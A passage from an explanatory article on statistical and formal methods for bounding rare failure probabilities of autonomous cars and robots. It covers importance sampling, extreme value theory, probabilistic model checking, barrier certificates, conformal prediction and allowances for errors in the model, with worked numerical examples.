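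In the cyclist example, this removes the extreme weight of 9,000, but the developer would most likely still miss the crash and report 10⁻⁶. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs would come from natural traffic, and the chance that at least one of them includes the crash is 0.9%.

An upper bound can protect the developer where the estimate does not. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for weighted results that is valid for any number of runs, using what statisticians call an empirical Bernstein inequality. In a standard form of that inequality, the upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is

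estimate + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results, and M is the largest weight that any failure could have, including failures that have not appeared in the runs. With M = 10 and 10,000 runs, the last term alone is 0.86% at 95% confidence, so the developer could claim only that the car fails in fewer than about 0.9% of runs. This bound is far too loose to be useful, and reducing the last term to 10⁻⁵ would take 8.6 million runs.

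The bound becomes tight if the developer can show that every possible failure has a small weight. In the braking example, where each crash had a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the last term is below 10⁻⁹ after 200,000 runs. This relies on knowing that the car never fails without violent braking. A developer who uses the smaller M without proving this is again assuming that no failure mode is missing.

Dietrich and colleagues apply their method to starting conditions that a simplified model predicts are safe, and estimate how often these lead to unsafe behaviour in a more realistic simulator. A statistical model first estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe runs, and the sampler then concentrates on the risky side. According to DNV, the resulting bounds were tighter than those from plain simulation for a car with adaptive cruise control and a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. DNV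 acknowledges that such a bound depends on the simulator, the assumed operating distribution and the statistical conditions behind the formula.

### Assuming a shape for the failure region

Arief and colleagues deal with undiscovered failures by assuming that the failure region has a shape property they call orthogonal monotonicity. They describe each scenario by several numbers, such as how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and how slippery the road is. They assume that if the car fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as extreme in all of these numbers, so if it is safe in one scenario, it is safe in every milder one.

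This assumption can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. Suppose two independent hazards each follow a standard normal distribution, and the car passes one simulation with both set to 5. It can then fail only if at least one hazard exceeds 5, and the probability of that is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Plain simulation would need more than five million runs without a failure to establish the same bound at 95% confidence.

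The two-stage method of Arief and colleagues starts by running a batch of scenarios, which can come from any search method. It counts a scenario as safe if it is milder than one that ended safely, and counts all others as failures, including those in regions nobody has explored. An undiscovered failure mode therefore can't lower the upper bound on the probability of failure, and a poor search only makes the bound looser.

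The second stage estimates the probability of this enlarged failure region by importance sampling. The region's boundary has many corners, and the sampler has to cover the most likely point near each one. A neural network replaces the boundary with a smoother one that still encloses every possible failure. In a car-following test, this reduced the number of points the sampler had to cover from 5,644 to 42.

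In that test, a car followed another vehicle for 60 seconds while the lead vehicle's acceleration changed randomly every four seconds. Plain simulation produced no crash in 10,000 runs. Arief and colleagues say their method needs 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

The guarantee also requires the developer to know the distribution of the inputs, which must not have heavy tails. The assumption about shape is harder to accept. It is plausible for simple car-following, although the researchers describe even that as only close to monotone. In a city, a pedestrian who walks faster may be out of the way before the car arrives, and a neural network may misread a sign in moderate glare yet read it correctly in strong glare. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such cases and suggest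 that a learned change of variables might restore the required shape. Until someone shows how to verify that it does so for a real driving program, the method is most convincing for single components with a few well-understood hazards.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, both in simulation and on the road. Researchers can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, to estimate from near misses how often a crash will happen, without waiting for one.

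A common measure of a near miss is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. The analyst picks a threshold, such as one second, and records how far each near miss falls below it. A near miss of 0.8 seconds then has a shortfall of 0.2 seconds, and a collision, where the time is zero, has a shortfall of one second.

A theorem that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands established in the 1970s says that, for a wide class of distributions, such shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is extreme enough:

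P(shortfall > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/σ). When ξ is negative, no shortfall can exceed −σ/ξ. The analyst fits σ and ξ to the near misses, sets z to one second and multiplies the resulting probability by the number of near misses per mile.

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 near misses in a million miles, and σ is 0.1 seconds. The predicted crash rate depends heavily on the shape:

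| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 |

With 1,000 independent near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.03. If the estimate of ξ is zero, the uncertainty in σ and ξ makes the predicted crash rate uncertain by a factor of about 13 in either direction, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.0035 to 0.58 per million miles. A million miles without a crash would alone give an upper bound of 3.0 per million miles. The near misses therefore reduce the upper bound to about a fifth of that, if the extrapolation is valid.

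Extrapolating from near misses to crashes fails if the two have different causes. Most near misses may come from cars that detected the danger but braked a little late, while the worst crashes come from cars that never detected it. If failures to detect a pedestrian cause one crash every 10 million miles, they add 0.1 crashes per million miles, more than twice the 0.045 predicted above. The near misses recorded over a million miles would probably show no sign of these failures.

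The extrapolation can also predict too many crashes. Drivers and driving software brake or swerve hardest when a collision is imminent, which can make gaps just above zero rarer than the milder near misses suggest. Whether this happens depends on how small a gap must be to count as a near miss. A strict threshold leaves few data, and a generous one lets ordinary traffic determine the fit. Near misses that occur together, for instance in the same traffic jam, also provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

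Even a correct extrapolation predicts contacts of all severities together, so a guarantee about deaths or serious injuries also requires an estimate of how many crashes are that severe. The other common measure, time-to-collision, is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speeds, so it is not very informative when a driver is already braking.

Accelerated simulation can help check the extreme value formula. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that its weighted distributions of time-to-collision, distance between vehicles and post-encroachment time in near misses agreed with those from plain simulation. A developer could fit the formula to simulated near misses alone and compare its prediction with the simulated crash rate. Agreement would support using the formula on the road for the kinds of failure that the simulator can reproduce, but not for failures caused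 by a flaw that the simulator leaves out, such as a blind spot in a real camera.

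## Deriving a bound from a mathematical model

Estimating a failure probability from simulation or road records takes longer as failures become rarer. A developer who can describe the system by equations, or by a list of probabilities, can instead calculate a bound on that probability. The calculation covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including those that nobody has simulated. Its computing time depends mainly on the size of the model, so a bound of 10⁻⁹ need not take longer to calculate than a bound of 10⁻².

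### Probabilistic model checking

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a choice of actions in each state, and a probability of moving between states under each action. A state contains everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose a delivery robot is either on a clear path or close to a person. From the clear path, it reaches its destination with probability 0.99 and comes close to a person with probability 0.01. It can then stop or squeeze past. If it stops, it hits the person with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns to a clear path. If it squeezes past, it hits the person with probability 0.002 and otherwise reaches its destination. Let p be the chance of an eventual collision from the clear path, and q the chance when the robot is close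 to a person. For a robot that always stops,

p = 0.01q and q = 0.001 + 0.999p

These equations give q = 0.00101 and p = 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Squeezing past would give q = 0.002, so stopping is safer. The answer already includes trips on which the robot meets several people.

Larger models need a computer, which usually runs a method called value iteration. The method first gives every failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly updates the states that are not failures. For each action available in a state, it averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the smallest average becomes the state's new value. The values rise until they settle at the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from each state, so stopping too early understates the risk.

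The result needs no confidence level because it involves no sampling. It is a statement about the model, and it takes the transition probabilities as given.

Many models also contain steps that have no known probability. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) studies a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. A neural network searches camera images for the obstacle, and the car can brake only if the network detected it in at least two of the last three images. The chance of detection depends on the distance and on recent detections. Distance and speed vary continuously, so the researchers divide them into boxes to obtain a finite model. But two cars in the same box can end up in different boxes a moment later, and the model has no probability for either outcome. Assuming the worse outcome every time gives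 a valid but pessimistic lower bound on safety. Smaller boxes make the bound less pessimistic but add states to the model.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore delete the transitions that lead to safer boxes, assuming that being further from an obstacle is safer. This makes model checking about ten times faster. The result is provably cautious only if the assumption always holds, and it can fail because the camera may see the obstacle better from closer up. In their tests, the assumption failed in some states, but the method never overstated safety.

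### A left turn with a 0.9999 guarantee

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) applied model checking to a car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights. One other car and one pedestrian may cross its path. At each step, the car can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. The probability that it completes the turn without a collision must be at least 0.9999.

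The researchers divided positions into steps of two metres and vehicle speeds into steps of two metres per second. This gave 204 states for the turning car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. A joint model has one state for every combination of these, or about 23 million. A second oncoming car would raise the number to 19 billion. Halving the steps for position and speed would roughly quadruple the states of each participant, so the joint model would grow about 64-fold.

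Bouton and colleagues solved two separate models instead of the joint one, the first with only the pedestrian and the second with only the other car. The turning car could take only actions that were acceptable in both. If there were none, it braked hard, which they consider always safe in this scenario. They therefore never calculated the figure of 0.9999 for all three participants together. Even if the car met both separate limits, the two risks could add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice what the requirement allows.

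A reinforcement learning program then learned to make the turn quickly, using only acceptable actions. It had no collisions in 10,000 simulated turns with both the other car and the pedestrian. A program that learned from rewards and penalties alone crashed in 0.96% of turns, and one with handwritten rules crashed in 3.62%. But from 10,000 turns without a collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the test was too short to confirm the guarantee.

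The method of Bouton and colleagues doesn't establish that the guarantee carries over to the trained car, although they state that it does. They call an action acceptable if the car could still meet the limit by behaving as safely as possible from then on. But the trained car can choose another barely acceptable action at the next step. Suppose waiting at the intersection carries a 0.00009 risk of being hit each time, and the car could cross without any risk whenever it chose. Waiting is acceptable at every step, because the probability of avoiding a collision is 0.99991, above the required 0.9999. A car that waits 100 times before crossing has a 0.9% chance of being hit. The developer can check whether the trained car meets the limit by running the model checker again with the car's actions fixed.

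Even a sound guarantee of 0.9999 would be far too weak for a fleet. If 10,000 cars each made ten such turns a day, it would allow ten collisions a day. If one collision in 100 is fatal and a ten-mile trip, at an average of 25 miles per hour, includes one such turn, the permitted risk of death is 25 times the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

A developer who wanted the model checker to verify a limit of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴ would probably need a much finer grid and many more states. The real car moves continuously, so its risk at any moment is interpolated from nearby grid points. Bouton and colleagues suggest using a stricter threshold to allow for the interpolation error, but for a limit of 10⁻⁸, that error would have to be below 10⁻⁸.

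### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate removes the need to list the states. It is a function B that gives each state of the system a number, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. The developer has to prove four things about it:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most γ in every starting state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is at most c above its present value.

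It then follows that

P(failure within T steps) ≤ γ + cT

To see why, suppose we halt the system at its first failure, or after T steps if it hasn't failed by then. The expected value of B is at most γ at the start and rises by at most c per step, so it is at most γ + cT when we halt. B is then at least 1 if the system has failed and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure. That probability therefore can't exceed γ + cT.

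*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces this approach to Kushner in 1967 and to Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012. If c is zero, the bound is γ however long the system runs. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) explains that this case relies on Ville's inequality, which also limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 when she bets against a true claim. B corresponds to her money.

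Few real systems allow a useful bound on the risk of failure over all time. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, point out that a system with normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit, is certain to leave its safe region eventually. A fleet operator therefore needs a bound for a stated period, such as an hour.

### How loose a valid bound can be

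Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres. At each step the steering halves this distance, and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres are added:

x′ = 0.5x + noise

The car starts in the centre and is unsafe if it gets more than a metre away. We want to bound the chance that this happens within 100 steps.

The simplest candidate is B = x², which is 0 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region. Its expected value after one step is 0.25x² + 0.0025, so its expected rise is 0.0025 − 0.75x². This is largest at x = 0, which gives c = 0.0025. The bound is 100 × 0.0025, or 0.25.

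For B = x⁴, the expected value after one step is 0.0625x⁴ + 0.00375x² + 0.00001875. The expected rise is at most 0.0000225, which occurs where x² = 0.002. The bound falls to 0.00225, and steeper functions lower it further.

| Barrier B | Upper bound on failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| x² | 0.25 |
| x⁴ | 0.00225 |
| x⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| e^(100(x² − 1)) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴² |
| True probability | below 10⁻⁶⁰ |

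The true probability is so small because the standard deviation of x never exceeds 5.8 centimetres, which puts the edge of the safe region more than 17 standard deviations away.

All four bounds are correct, but a developer who found only the first would have to report a failure risk of up to 25% for a car that almost never leaves its lane. A high bound can therefore come from a weak proof as well as from a dangerous system.

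The bound from x² is loose because the proof uses the largest one-step increase in the expected value of x² for all 100 steps. That increase occurs only when the car is exactly in the centre, where it is in the least danger. When the car is more than 5.8 centimetres from the centre, the expected value falls, but the proof does not use this fact. Steeper functions are almost flat near the centre, so their expected values rise much less there.

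The bounds also get looser over time. If the car takes ten steps a second, 100 steps last ten seconds. The bound from x² reaches 1 after 40 seconds and is uninformative from then on, while the bound from x⁴ reaches 0.81 within an hour.

This example is simple enough that we can guess a good function and check the answer. In general we can do neither, and for some systems no function that researchers have tried has worked. Laurenti and Lahijanian examined a system with no steering, in which the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the starting point is within 0.25 of the centre and the period is ten steps. They compared barriers with a grid method that divides the safe region into cells and assumes the worst point in each cell.

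| Method | Upper bound on failure within ten steps |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier of degree 4 | 17% |
| Polynomial barrier of degree 12 or 16 | 16% |
| Neural network barrier | 20% |
| Grid of 20 cells | 25% |
| Grid of 100 cells | 2.5% |
| True probability | 1.2% |

Raising the degree of the polynomial from 12 to 16 brought no improvement. They also tried a function that is exactly 1 in the unsafe region and 0 elsewhere, but it gives no guarantee. A system at the very edge of the safe region has about a 50% chance of leaving it at the next step, so c is about 0.5 and the bound over ten steps is far above 1.

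Laurenti and Lahijanian show that both methods approximate the same calculation, which starts at the last step and works backward to find the chance of failure from each state. The grid follows this calculation step by step, so its answer approaches the true probability as the cells shrink. A barrier replaces the calculation with a single function and a single worst-case rise, and its result is not guaranteed to be close to the true probability. However, the number of cells a grid needs grows quickly with the number of variables. A hundred cells are enough for one variable, but five variables at the same resolution would need ten billion.

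An upper bound on the failure probability can exceed the acceptable threshold because the system is unsafe or because the proof is too conservative. A lower bound helps the developer tell which. The grid calculation gives a lower bound if it uses the best point in each cell instead of the worst. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* derives similar bounds with barrier functions. If even the lower bound is above the threshold, a better proof won't help and the developer has to change the system.

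### Certificates for neural network controllers

For polynomial equations, a computer can often find B by sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, so the computer looks for a B that turns each of the four conditions into such a sum. This is a convex problem, which has efficient solution methods, but its size grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for two variables, 1,001 for ten and about 4.6 million for 100.

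Because a neural network is not a polynomial, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, divide the safe region into small pieces and enclose the network's output in each piece between two linear functions. They then search for a polynomial B that works for everything between the two. The method handled networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. If no B gives a strong enough safety guarantee, Mazouz and colleagues compute corrections to the controls and apply them only in the regions that contribute to the risk.

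B can also be a neural network, which can take more complicated shapes. Training on sample states isn't enough to make such a certificate valid, because the conditions must also hold for every state in between. A common check, described in *VeRecycle* (2025), divides the state space into cells and bounds how much the network's output can vary within each one. Older methods train a candidate, check it, and train again if the check fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into the training by using whole sets of states at once. When the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid.

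*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for systems with continuous random disturbances. Its certificate V is at most 1 where the system starts and at least L where it is unsafe. The expected value of V falls everywhere in between until the system reaches its goal. The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/L. This is the barrier bound with c = 0 and the barrier function scaled up by L.

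A guarantee of 95% needs L = 20, while a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ needs L = 100 million. A network whose output has to rise that steeply is hard to train and hard to check. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) reduces the range by having the network represent the natural logarithm of the certificate, which turns 100 million into about 18.

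Kong and colleagues added variables to one standard random process and measured how the computation required grew. All the guarantees in the table are for 95%.

| Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. With a newer method, going from four variables to five made the computation 27 times longer. If each further variable did the same, ten variables would take about 50,000 years.

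They also trained controllers and certificates together. Their most realistic example is NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. They modelled its motion with three variables. Training took 23 hours and produced a certificate that the chance of a safe transition is at least 95%. The controller succeeded in every simulation, so this bound may be very loose, but simulations can show that the true chance is close to 100% only if there are enough of them.

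### Verifying systems with thousands of variables

Some recent proofs cover far larger systems by exploiting special structure in those systems. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, verified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000 variables. They report that competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory on such problems.

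The method requires the system to be monotone. In a monotone traffic network, adding cars to any road now never leaves fewer cars on any road later. The method also requires that if one level of congestion is unsafe, every heavier level is unsafe too. If the network stays safe when it starts with the heaviest traffic in a cell, it also stays safe when it starts with any lighter traffic in that cell, so the developer can check a few extreme points instead of the whole interior. Under mild conditions on the cells, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

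Alavi and colleagues prove that the system never enters an unsafe state under any disturbance in a given range. The result contains no probability, so it can't be compared directly with a failure rate, and it doesn't cover rare disturbances outside the range. Their traffic network also describes only flow along roads, which is much simpler than how one car deals with a cyclist. Individual encounters are often not monotone, as with the pedestrian who is safer when walking faster. The researchers argue that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. In principle, this extends the method to more systems, though the bound proved for the larger system may be looser.

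### Guarantees from passing samples

When a model is too large to check completely, a developer can check random samples of it. The calculation follows the one for a clean driving record. If a condition fails with probability ε or more, the chance that N independent samples all satisfy it is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. To make this chance no larger than β, the developer needs

N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε)

N passing samples then give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that the violation probability is below ε, with at most a probability β that the samples were misleading.

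For ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻⁶, about 13,800 samples are enough. Reducing β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number, so very high confidence takes little extra computation. Reducing ε increases the number in inverse proportion, so bounding the risk of rare failures takes many samples even with a mathematical model. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and β = 10⁻⁶, the developer needs 1.4 billion samples, which would take 25 days on 500 processor cores at the speed of the simple highway simulation from 2021.

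The choice of statistical bound can greatly increase the number of samples needed. He and colleagues mention two bounds that researchers use in statistical model checking, which samples runs from a transition model. When no sample contains a failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the formula above. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but ignores how little the number of rare events varies. For ε = 10⁻⁸, it would require about 7 × 10¹⁶ samples, 50 million times as many as Clopper–Pearson.

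The formula applies only if the developer fixes the condition before drawing the samples. If the developer uses the same samples to design the certificate, it may fit them and fail elsewhere, just as a curve with enough parameters can pass through any set of points. The scenario approach corrects for this. Its name uses "scenario" for any random sample, such as a state of the system. The developer chooses the certificate that gives the best guarantee while satisfying the conditions at every sample. In the version that Kong and colleagues use, the required number is

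N ≥ 2(ln(1/β) + d) / ε

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. With 1,000 parameters, ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻⁶, the developer needs about two million samples instead of 13,800. The theorem also requires a convex problem, so Kong and colleagues train the network first and then adjust only its last layer. Without this adjustment, at least one sample violated a condition in every case they tried.

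If a developer tests the finished certificate on fresh samples, the simple formula applies whatever the number of parameters. But the certificate has to pass on every sample, and a developer who adjusts it after a failure has to test it again on new samples.

Sampling allowed Kong and colleagues to handle ten variables. With a million samples, they took 94 seconds to obtain a certificate for a 99.9994% chance of reaching the goal safely. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a region containing at most 0.013% of the sampled distribution of states.

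The figure of 99.9994% holds only if the conditions are also true inside that small region, as the researchers acknowledge. A developer can't repair the guarantee by adding 0.013% to the failure probability, because ε measures how often the sampler picks a state in the region, while safety depends on how often the system goes there. A region that takes up 0.013% of the state space could lie on the path that an aircraft follows on every flight. This problem disappears if each sample is a complete trip from the scenario distribution and the condition is that the trip ends safely. ε is then the failure rate itself, but the developer needs the same 1.4 billion runs as in plain simulation.

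He and colleagues raise a related objection to sets of states that the system has only a small probability of leaving at each step. An analyst who relies on such a set must treat every state outside it as unsafe, although most of these states may be harmless. The small probabilities also add up. If the system has a 10⁻³ probability of leaving the set at each step and takes ten steps a second, its chance of leaving within a minute can be as high as 45%.

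### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any prediction program, without assumptions about how the program works. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. The developer measures the prediction error in 999 past cases and finds that the 990th smallest is 0.8 metres. The car draws a circle of that radius around each new predicted position and keeps out of it.

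A new pedestrian will be inside the circle with probability at least 99%. The proof uses only symmetry. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the 990 smallest with probability 990/1,000.

The method has the same difficulty with rare failures as other sampling methods. To cover all but one case in 100 million, the developer needs at least 99,999,999 past cases. With that many, the radius is the largest error among them. With fewer, the only circle that meets the guarantee is infinitely large.

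The 99% is an average over cases. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 is a running child. The circle could contain 99.9% of other pedestrians and only 82% of running children, and the average would still be 99%. A developer who wants a guarantee for running children has to calibrate a separate circle on enough past cases that involve them. No one can do this for every kind of pedestrian and every situation, because dividing the cases further leaves fewer in each group.

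The average is also taken over the sets of past cases that the developer could have collected. Another 999 cases would have given a slightly different radius. About 95% of the time, the true coverage of the calibrated radius is between 98.3% and 99.5%. A probably approximately correct guarantee is stricter because it limits the chance that a particular set of cases gives coverage below the stated level. The developer can obtain one by choosing a somewhat larger radius.

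Coverage of 99% per prediction is also much weaker than 99% per trip. A car that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and about 360 of them would fall outside their circles. The developer can instead treat each trip as one case and rank the trips by their largest error. The guarantee then covers whole trips, but each case takes a whole trip to collect and the circles become larger.

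The bound depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. Successive images from the same drive are too similar to count as separate cases. Pedestrians in another city may move differently, and new software may make different errors. The car's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. Suppose the developer recorded the past cases with human drivers, and the driverless car gives pedestrians more room. Pedestrians may then step out in front of it more often, and the old errors no longer show how large the new ones will be. The developer then has to collect new cases with the driverless car on the road, where pedestrians' behaviour may already be affected by the margin that the developer needs those cases to set.

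## Allowing for errors in the model

A failure rate that a developer calculates from equations or estimates in a simulator describes the model, and the real car may fail more often. To turn the result into a claim about the road, the developer has to add an allowance for the ways in which the model could be wrong. He and colleagues divide this allowance into three errors:

true failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + distribution error + sampling error + behaviour error

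The distribution error comes from scenarios that are more or less common on the road than in the simulator. The sampling error comes from running only a limited number of scenarios. The behaviour error comes from differences between how the real and simulated cars perform, for instance if the real brakes respond more slowly. A proof that covers every state of a model has no sampling error, but it still needs allowances for the other two errors.

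The developer also has to combine the confidence levels. If each of the three errors is bounded with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three bounds hold may be as low as 85%. To reach 95% overall, the developer needs about 98.3% for each.

### What limits each error

The sampling error is the easiest to control, because the developer can measure it and reduce it with more computing time. He and colleagues estimate it with the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. They acknowledge that this gives no guaranteed upper bound. The approximation is especially poor for rare failures. If no simulated run fails, the observed variance is zero, and so is the estimated error, however few runs there were. The exact formula for clean records avoids this problem.

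He and colleagues bound the distribution error by multiplying the largest gap between the true and modelled probability of any one scenario by the number of scenarios in which the car fails. For continuous scenarios, they use probability densities and the volume of the failure region. Suppose a model divides traffic into a billion scenarios, 1,000 of which lead to failure, and no probability is wrong by more than 10⁻¹². The distribution error is then at most 10⁻⁹. But a developer can hardly verify that every probability is that accurate, and must already know how many scenarios lead to failure to calculate the bound. He and colleagues concede that data about the worst scenarios may be too scarce to improve the model there.

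They give no numerical bound for the behaviour error. Testing in the real operating environment would remove it, but they note that this does not scale well. They suggest using more realistic simulators or adjusting the simulated results based on real tests, but both approaches still require someone to measure the remaining error.

### Three ways to measure the distance between distributions

Suppose the simulated failure rate is 10⁻⁸, and the sampling and behaviour errors are zero. The upper bound on the true rate then depends on how we measure the distance between the true and modelled scenario distributions.

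Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0.01 between a model of city traffic and the real traffic would be an impressive fit, but it allows the model's probability for any event to be wrong by up to one percentage point. If the model gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ that the car fails, the true probability could be as high as 0.01 + 10⁻⁸. A distance of 10⁻⁸ would solve this, but nobody could confirm a distance that small. Even measuring the frequency of one common event, such as a red light on arrival at a junction, to within 10⁻⁸ would take about 10¹⁶ observations.

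Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two distributions by ratio. For each scenario we take the natural logarithm of its true probability divided by its modelled probability, then average over scenarios from the true distribution. The result is in nats, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. Sorting all scenarios into "failure" and "no failure" can't increase the divergence. If the divergence is at most 0.001 nats, the true failure rate p and the modelled rate q therefore satisfy

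p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.001

For a simulated rate of q = 10⁻⁸, the largest possible p is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 12,000 times higher. If the 0.001 nats were instead the divergence from the model to the true distribution, p could be as high as about 10⁻³.

The most useful assumption is that no scenario is more than M times as likely on the road as in the model. If the failure rate in the model is at most 10⁻⁸, the true failure rate is then at most M × 10⁻⁸.

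| Assumption | Highest true failure rate if the simulated rate is 10⁻⁸ | Value needed to keep the true rate below 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 nats | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ nats |
| Ratio cap M of 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 2 |

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain why the Kullback–Leibler divergence controls rare events so poorly. It limits only the average logarithm of the ratio, and a very rare event can become thousands of times more likely without changing that average much. They use Rényi divergences instead, which limit averages of powers of the ratio. Let K be the average of the ratio raised to the power α, taken over scenarios from the model, with α greater than 1. Their bound then becomes

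true failure rate ≤ K^(1/α) × q^(1 − 1/α)

With K = 2 and q = 10⁻⁸, the bound is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for α = 2, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for α = 4 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for α = 8. The assumption gets stronger as α rises, and for very large α it amounts to a cap on the ratio. Higher powers also give more weight to scenarios with the largest ratios, which are often the rarest, so K becomes harder to estimate.

### Checking the cap in the tail

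Birrell and colleagues call a cap on the ratio of true to modelled probability "an untenable restriction in many cases", because the true probabilities must then fall at least as fast as the modelled ones in the tail. Suppose a model describes how hard the vehicle ahead brakes by a standard normal variable, and the car crashes when this variable exceeds 5.61, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the model. If the real standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the ratio grows without limit as braking gets harder, so no cap exists. The true crash rate, however, is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, 17 times the modelled rate.

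A developer can check a cap for groups of scenarios that are common enough to count. In the earlier braking example, violent braking occurred on one trip in 100,000, so ten million recorded trips would contain about 100 cases. If they contained exactly 100, we could conclude with 95% confidence that violent braking is at most 18% more common than the model assumes. The recordings can come from any vehicles on the same roads, so they are much easier to collect than crashes of the car under test.

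But the crashes may all happen under some further condition, such as violent braking on a wet bend, and that combination may be a thousand times rarer. If the model gives a group of scenarios a probability of 10⁻⁸, the developer needs at least 150 million recorded trips to show with 95% confidence that the group is at most twice as common in reality, and more if any of those trips falls in the group. For scenarios too rare to count, the cap remains an assumption about the shape of the tail.

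### Markov models with interval probabilities

Developers can also build the uncertainty into the model. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) specifies that the lower limits for the possible next states must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. Otherwise, no set of probabilities within those limits could add up to 1. Developers then calculate the worst case among all the models that the ranges allow.

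*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of such models by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes the calculation as a game. The system picks an action, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. Value iteration works much as before, except that at each update the computer first gives the most dangerous next states as much probability as the intervals allow, then chooses the action with the lowest resulting risk.

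The delivery robot in the last section had a 0.01 chance of coming close to a person and a 0.001 chance of hitting them if it stopped. Suppose these figures come from 100 close encounters in 10,000 tests of a clear path and 10 collisions with a dummy in 10,000 tests of stopping. The upper limits on the two probabilities, each with 97.5% confidence, are 0.0122 and 0.0018. For a robot that always stops, the worst-case probability of a collision on a trip is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ for the single-valued model. This bound has a confidence of at least 95% because it combines two 97.5% limits.

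The more transitions a model has, the more confidence is needed in the interval for each one. With 1,000 intervals, each needs a confidence of 99.995% for all of them to hold with 95% confidence. This raises the upper limit for the collision test from 0.0018 to only 0.0029.

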